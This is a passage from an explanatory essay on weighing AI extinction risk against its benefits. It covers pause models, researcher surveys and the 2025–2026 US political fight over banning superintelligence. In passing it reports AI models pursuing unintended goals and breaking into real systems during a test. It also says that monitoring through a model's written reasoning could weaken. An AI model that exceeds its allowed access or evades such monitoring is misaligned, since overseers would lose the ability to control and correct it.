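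Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until it exists and then pausing before wide release. In one of his scenarios, which also accounts for people preferring to get the benefits sooner, the best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20%. But he thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it would lose its lead if it paused that long alone. Its rivals would have to pause too, which makes this another cooperation problem.

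He lists many ways a pause could go badly, such as work moving to secret or military projects or a temporary ban becoming permanent. These are good reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that companies would manage to stop at the last moment, when the most money is at stake. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

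The case for hurrying would weaken if people could live longer without superintelligence. In the same scenario, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years if ordinary medicine cuts the death rate as much as superintelligence would. A narrower AI might help find drugs that do this, although Bostrom thinks clinical trials would keep the drugs from saving many lives quickly.

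Small mistakes can also change the recommendations. Houlden (2024) extended Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses. In 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code, and the corrected results favored pausing in some cases.

### When future generations count

Bostrom reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counts everyone who might ever live. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny part of what humanity could achieve, while extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

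The two papers count different people, so they don't contradict each other. This example again starts with a 20% risk, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. It also includes an invented 0.1% chance each year that humanity dies out from something other than AI.

| Who counts | Main cost of waiting a year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | About 2.5% of them die | 8 months | 19% |
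| Everyone who might ever live | A 0.1% chance of extinction from another cause | 29 years | 0.9% |

About half the people alive today would die during the 29 years. This will seem outrageous to someone who thinks that possible future people have no claim to be born, but a small loss to someone who counts them equally with people alive today. A superintelligence could improve every estimate in the table, but better estimates would not settle whose interests should be counted.

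Even when the calculation includes the future, launching AGI before the risk is tiny can be the best choice. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) also weighs the risk of launching against other dangers to humanity. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be rational to accept. He also warns that selfish people who care about their own survival should accept even larger risks.

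Jones finds that giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future generations count for more. But if AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. That result assumes people who turn down AI will never find another way to halve the death rate, which is hard to believe over thousands of years.

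### Risks that people have not agreed to

A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, but nobody can ask eight billion people to consent to the launch of a superintelligence. If 60% of people wanted to launch it, the other 40% would have to take the same risk. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as saying that his former employers are "gambling with our lives", a complaint that would stand even if the odds were good.

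Governments impose some risks without asking each person, but they keep those risks small. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that an industrial site should not normally expose a member of the public to more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year. A 10% chance of extinction would expose each person to about the same risk of death as a thousand years at that limit.

Supporters of an early launch can answer that a ban is also imposed on people, since an 80-year-old who would gladly take the gamble may die because others refused it. This objection has some force, but most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, especially when the rescue might not work. The 80-year-old also can't take the gamble without making everyone else take it. A democratic vote might authorize a government to accept some risk for its own citizens, but not for people in other countries.

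### What AI researchers expect

The best-known estimates of the risk come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version of the question in 2023, with a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2%.

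AI Impacts published its latest results in September 2026, from a survey it ran in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median estimate of the risk had doubled to 10%, but the average had risen only to 18.3%. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

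Many of the same people expect AI to do a lot of good. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from machines better than people at every task were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a much smaller October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, of whom 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run and 9.7% expected an extremely bad one.

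The main weakness of the AI Impacts survey is that few people answered it. In 2024, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and about 10% replied. It analysed 1,580 of the replies. If the researchers who didn't reply would have given an average of 2%, the average for everyone invited would be under 4%.

The direction of this bias is unknown. Worried researchers may be more likely to answer, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that such surveys may also attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject shows how much selection can matter. Before the event began, its median estimate on a slightly different question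 was around 50%.

The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, refused to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions were written from the viewpoint of people who already believe in the danger. In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098. Since they gave such different dates for such similar events, their estimates of the risk of extinction are unlikely to be precise.

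*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models to estimate that risk. Their answer of 10% matches the researchers' latest median, but it doesn't add much evidence because the models learned from human writing, which includes reports of earlier surveys.

A 10% risk of extinction would be easily acceptable under Bostrom's formula. Under Jones's, it would be too high if γ is 2 and AI brings only wealth, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. However, the survey's 10% includes disempowerment, which people might survive, and it is not an estimate of what would happen if somebody launched a superintelligence tomorrow. A launch tomorrow could be much more dangerous than the average of all the futures researchers had in mind.

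### From near-certain death to no risk at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Developers train neural networks without designing their inner workings, so they can't inspect a system's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect that a system able to change itself would not keep the goals its developers tried to train into it.

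If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, launching now would be a mistake even by Bostrom's formula, because a 1% chance of 1,400 years of life averages 14 years, which is less than 40. If research removed a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait under his basic model would be about 16 years. Much of their disagreement is therefore factual, about how large the risk is and how fast research can reduce it. The evidence from 2026 partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares, since AI models pursued things their makers hadn't intended, but it doesn't show that every attempt to build a superintelligence would end in death.

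Some other specialists give high numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, though he gave no number. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

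Jensen Huang, who as head of Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer, called the extinction risk nonsense in July 2026. No machine has ever wiped out a species, and all these percentages are guesses, but not knowing the risk doesn't make it zero. To meet the strictest limit in Jones's table, Huang would need some reason to think the risk is below 1.9%.

Another argument for building the machine is that it would remove more danger than it adds, for example by stopping engineered plagues. This depends on how large the other dangers are. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of a catastrophe that permanently ruins humanity's future at about one in six over the next century, including one in ten from AI. By his estimates, all the other risks total about 7%, so even a machine that removed them all would lower the overall risk only if it were safer than he expects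 AI to be. Someone who thinks engineered plagues are much more dangerous than Ord does could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

### Outcomes between extinction and success

Most of these formulas allow only two outcomes, death for everyone or a much better life for everyone. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that people could keep AI under control and still end up with a terrible future. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a few years, governments would have to make one hard-to-reverse decision after another about new weapons, the rights of digital minds and who owns resources in space.

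They also fear that a small group could take all the power. Today, even a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with obedient machines in those jobs wouldn't need the loyalty of these people.

Specialists take milder versions of this danger seriously. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that two of them will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Such governments might not last, but MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about power that nobody could ever take back.

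The possibility of a lasting tyranny can greatly reduce the risk of extinction that people could accept. On Jones's scale with γ at 2, life today is 6 and life with unlimited wealth is 7. If life under a permanent tyranny would be 2, and we ignore ordinary growth, people could accept a 14% risk of extinction when there is no chance of tyranny. They could accept only 7% with a 10% chance of tyranny, and none with a 20% chance. Longer lives wouldn't necessarily help, because people might spend 1,400 years under the same ruler.

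## The political fight over building superintelligence, 2025–2026

In 2025 and 2026, politicians, companies and voters, mostly in the United States, argued over who gets to decide whether to build superintelligence. No formula for weighing its benefits against the risk of extinction can settle that question. People who oppose each other on climate change have sometimes taken the same side, so the dispute offers early evidence of whether the prospect of superintelligence can change politics.

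### From a call for a ban to an offer of limits

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supported building it and most scientists agreed that developers could do so safely. Those who signed included Geoffrey Hinton, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The following month OpenAI asked only that nobody deploy a superintelligence without robust ways to align and control it, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*.

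Pressure then came from inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,134 people at companies including OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) counts the letter among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal. In September, after OpenAI's models broke into real systems during a test, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. He warned that AI could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control it, and Altman agreed with him.

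Trump wrote on 21 September, in a post quoted by Townhall, that the people now predicting disaster from AI were the ones who had said global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. He called the AI warnings a bigger hoax than climate change and promised to "only encourage" the technology.

Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause other advanced AI until federal safety rules exist, and create a government department to oversee the industry. Violators could get up to 20 years in prison, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

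At the end of the month, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and largely about internal and external auditors, though the accord leaves room for later regulation.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. On 22 November Alexandr Wang of Meta warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself, and that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out in Common Dreams that Wang hadn't said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it.

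OpenAI published its own statement on 30 November, the same day Amodei called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent testing and oversight. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. A new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze campaign.

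Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January, but it is unlikely to become law. Democrats will hold 56 of 100 seats in the new Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the ban, that would require 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Narrower rules, such as compulsory incident reporting, have a better chance.

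### What OpenAI offers to limit

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control by building it. They do not promise to stop, and they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023 that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable, and the company could still believe that.

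Altman and Brockman propose that AI companies agree on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may be, and raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. Researchers now do this partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman has said this method may become less effective as models do more of their computing without writing it down.

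They worry that even a perfectly aligned machine could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it. This is close to Sparrow's objection that a friendly superintelligence would make people its pets. Altman used much the same image in November when he said, "I don't want to be a Labrador."

To compare models, they suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pN, then

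perplexity = (p1 × p2 × ... × pN)^(-1/N)

Suppose a model gives the first word of a two-word text a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen at random among four words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, is useful for tracking progress from one model to the next but is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse than even small language models at this task, and those models were nowhere near superintelligent. Perplexity also doesn't capture the gains from later training and better tools, which can make a model much more capable, and a limit on one copy wouldn't limit 10,000 copies working together. A company under commercial pressure would have good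 reason to improve everything that perplexity doesn't measure.

Constantin also points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Some critics suspect that AI companies want rules that change little. Brockman is a backer of Leading the Future, a political network that announced about $100 million in 2025 to influence AI policy and has supported candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman, who runs the reform group Issue One, says the industry is asking for regulation that doesn't do "too much". Townhall's writer fears that the companies would benefit from regulation by capturing the regulator. Expensive tests could keep out small competitors, but a cap on capability would hurt the leading company most, because its rivals could catch up while it waited. Whatever its motives,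 OpenAI makes a sound argument that no company can risk being cautious alone.

### How the wording changes the answer

Several polls from the autumn of 2026 found Americans worried about AI, but they measured different worries.

| Poll | Who answered | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% |
| Bryson Gillette, late September | 1,000 registered voters | Companies should not build superintelligent AI | 58% |
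| Politico, published 16 September | Americans | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 63% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Americans | AI poses a high risk of human extinction | 33% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Americans | AI is bad for society | 57% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Americans | AI is bad for me personally | 49% |

The 63% and the 33% may reflect the same public opinion, because the pollsters used different thresholds. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone could reasonably call that risk moderate or high. Answers also depend on whether the question is about harm to the respondent or to society. In The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, although most think it is bad for society.

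CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not end it. In a survey of about 2,000 adults that the Future of Life Institute published alongside its 2025 statement, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that nobody ever should. That 64% includes both people who might accept OpenAI's rising limits and people who would prefer Sanders's permanent ban.

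The communications firm Bryson Gillette asked more directly about superintelligence, which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 61% of respondents thought people would keep little or no control over it. The Sanders bill seems to cover more systems. It would ban any AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions or could threaten humanity, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Some people would say the models of late 2026 already come close to that, so voters who oppose superintelligence may still disagree about what a ban should cover.

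### A smaller gap than on climate change

Democrats and Republicans are closer on AI than on global warming, which suggests that AI has not simply become part of that older fight.

| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is a major threat to the country (Pew, 2022) | 78% | 23% | 55 |
| AI poses a high risk of more economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 |
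| AI's effect on the environment is very or extremely worrying | about 67% | about 40% | about 27 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI poses a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI poses a high risk that people lose the ability to decide for themselves | 68% | 55% | 13 |

The climate figures are older than the rest, and the questions aren't identical, so the exact differences mean less than their order. The parties are furthest apart on AI where it touches subjects they already fought over, such as inequality and the environment, and closest on the fear that people will lose control of their own decisions. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, also found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, want the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human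 control. Republicans care more than Democrats about competing with China, and Democrats care more about the environment.

Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

Opinion on AI may have started to divide by party, as opinion on global warming did. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, about half of each party said that global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, roughly three-quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. When Reuters/Ipsos asked in May 2023 whether AI could threaten humanity's future, 61% of Americans agreed, including 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters. The 2026 polls used different questions, but Democrats were more worried than Republicans in all of them.

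By comparing AI with global warming, Trump encouraged Republicans to treat the two issues alike. A majority of Republicans still said that AI was moving too fast in AP-NORC interviews that began three days after his post, but that is too soon to test a president's influence. Doubt about the AI warnings is also easier to defend than doubt about global warming, because thermometers have recorded the warming, while nobody can measure the chance of extinction from AI.

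### Sanders, Bannon and the limits of their alliance

Sanders and Bannon both fear that a few rich companies are taking power from ordinary people and that AI will destroy jobs. But they have firmly opposed each other on climate. Sanders backed the Green New Deal, while Bannon pressed Trump to leave the Paris Agreement in 2017.

This kind of coalition won a vote in July 2025, when the Senate decided 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have kept states from regulating AI for years. Bannon and many Democrats had campaigned against the plan. In November 2026, House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation with more than two dozen members, according to Lau and colleagues. Some Republicans have also proposed ways to slow AI down.

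People as far apart politically as Sanders and Bannon can block something more easily than they can agree on what should replace it. Sanders wants a new federal department with the power to regulate a whole industry. Bannon, who called in 2017 for the "deconstruction of the administrative state", is unlikely to support that. Members of Congress also disagree about whether federal rules should replace state ones, and Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

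So the prospect of superintelligence has brought some opponents together on one question, but they haven't changed their minds about the role of government.

### Data centres and the midterm vote

The political effect was clearest in local fights over data centres. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on 3 November (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Nathaniel Persily of Stanford University said Democrats and Republicans differed little in places that passed restrictions. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had also campaigned against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

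The 40-to-1 score exaggerates how widespread the revolt was. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or required approval for new projects. Places where people were already angry were probably more likely to hold a vote.

Pollsters disagree about how much AI mattered in the election. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Brent Buchanan of the Republican firm Cygnal said only 1% named AI as what drove their vote. Both can be true, because an issue can be important to voters without being their main reason for choosing a candidate. Climate Power, a campaign group with an interest in such a finding, claims that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in closely fought areas.

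These votes weren't mainly about superintelligence either. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed a data centre in their community, including 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% distrust of AI or its makers, and 10% higher bills. Opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. This doesn't show that data centres changed votes, because people may adopt the views of candidates they already like.

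Some of the environmental worry looks misplaced. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka çevreye tehdit mi?* reports that 53% of the 3,424 people surveyed by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago in July 2026 were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* adds that only about three in ten were that concerned about meat production or air travel, each of which contributes far more to global warming than data centres do. But whatever data centres add to global warming, a family next to a new one may have good reason to worry about its own water and electricity bills.

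### Which threat should come first

People who agree that AI is dangerous still argue about which danger matters most. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, denies that superintelligence is coming and says the risk is "the technofascists" who control the software. Other critics point to surveillance, manipulation and automated warfare, none of which requires superintelligence. On this view, talk of extinction helps AI companies because it makes their products sound powerful and distracts from what they do now.

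Bhattacharya and Bera, who write a climate newsletter for the Indian newspaper Mint, similarly complained that AI had taken over much of the global conversation. They called the commonly quoted odds of catastrophe mathematically unscientific but thought people should still take them seriously.

Some evidence counts against the fear that worrying about extinction from AI makes people worry less about its present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Concern about AI's environmental effects also rose in the year when warnings of extinction became much more prominent.

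Legislators don't have time to address every worry voters have, however. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats could work from the White House's own March 2026 list, which includes protecting children and keeping electricity affordable. Those measures might pass. Penniman replies that AI is moving too quickly for Congress to take one issue at a time. He is right that a law on children's chatbots would miss the main danger if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the modest law would do more good.

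### What cheaper technology did to an old dispute

The events of 2025 and 2026 concern disputes about AI itself. They can't show that a superintelligence would settle other disputes, because no one has built one. The claim that it could "fix" the climate is still a forecast, and voters who oppose a data centre haven't voted on whether that forecast is right.

An earlier change in technology gives some idea of what to expect. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper between about 2012 and 2022, which made the technical part of dealing with climate change easier. But the parties grew further apart on the issue over the same decade. Pew found that the share of Democrats who considered climate change a major threat rose from 58% to 78%, while the share of Republicans hardly moved.

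Yet in those years Texas put up many more wind turbines and started building solar farms on a huge scale. It had Republican governors and was already the country's largest producer of wind power. Landowners and power companies could make money from turbines and solar farms without agreeing with Democrats about the climate. If a superintelligence made clean steel equally profitable, emissions might fall in the same way while the argument about climate continued.

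So far, AI has given people in the climate dispute new things to argue about, such as who pays for the power lines to data centres. OpenAI now treats the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as outside its machines' competence. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide it.

### Europe and China

Europeans have argued more about how to apply a law than whether to have one. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, which is roughly what many Democrats in Congress now want. A European code of practice lists loss of human control among those risks. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, but Meta refused. The Act doesn't ban superintelligence. Because most leading companies are American or Chinese, the EU has more power over what they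 sell in Europe than over what they build elsewhere. Some Europeans want to go further, and in November 2026 protesters held a March Against AI Extinction in London.

Competition with China is the main American argument against slowing down. "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in his September post. In November, Republicans and Democrats in Congress moved closer to agreeing to keep advanced chips from China, which would slow AI development there. This followed a scandal over Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman American officials suspected was a Chinese intelligence asset. Lau and colleagues report that the House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill. These restrictions could delay a Chinese superintelligence, but they also give China a reason to distrust any American proposal for a joint pause.

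How hard such a pause would be depends partly on how dangerous the two governments think the machine is. To use invented numbers, suppose a country values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10, a tie or a joint halt at 0, and extinction at −100. Suppose also that the risk of extinction is the same whether one country builds the machine or both do.

| Risk of extinction | This country's choice | Result if the other stops | Result if the other builds |
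|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Stop | 0 | -14.5 |
| 5% | Build | 4.5 | -5 |
| 20% | Stop | 0 | -28 |
| 20% | Build | -12 | -20 |

At a risk of 5%, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. So both build and end up with -5 instead of the 0 they would have had if both had stopped. This is the same cooperation problem as in the 100-country world. Above about 9%, a country no longer gains by building alone. At 20%, it wants to stop if the other stops, and it builds only because it fears the other is building.

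Better evidence about the risk could therefore make an agreement much easier, even between governments that share no values. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax will see no reason for an agreement. But each of two worried governments would still need proof that the other had stopped. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, and said that tracking their computing power and energy use could help. Inspectors could start with large data centres, which are hard to hide, but it would be harder for them to tell what the computers inside were doing.
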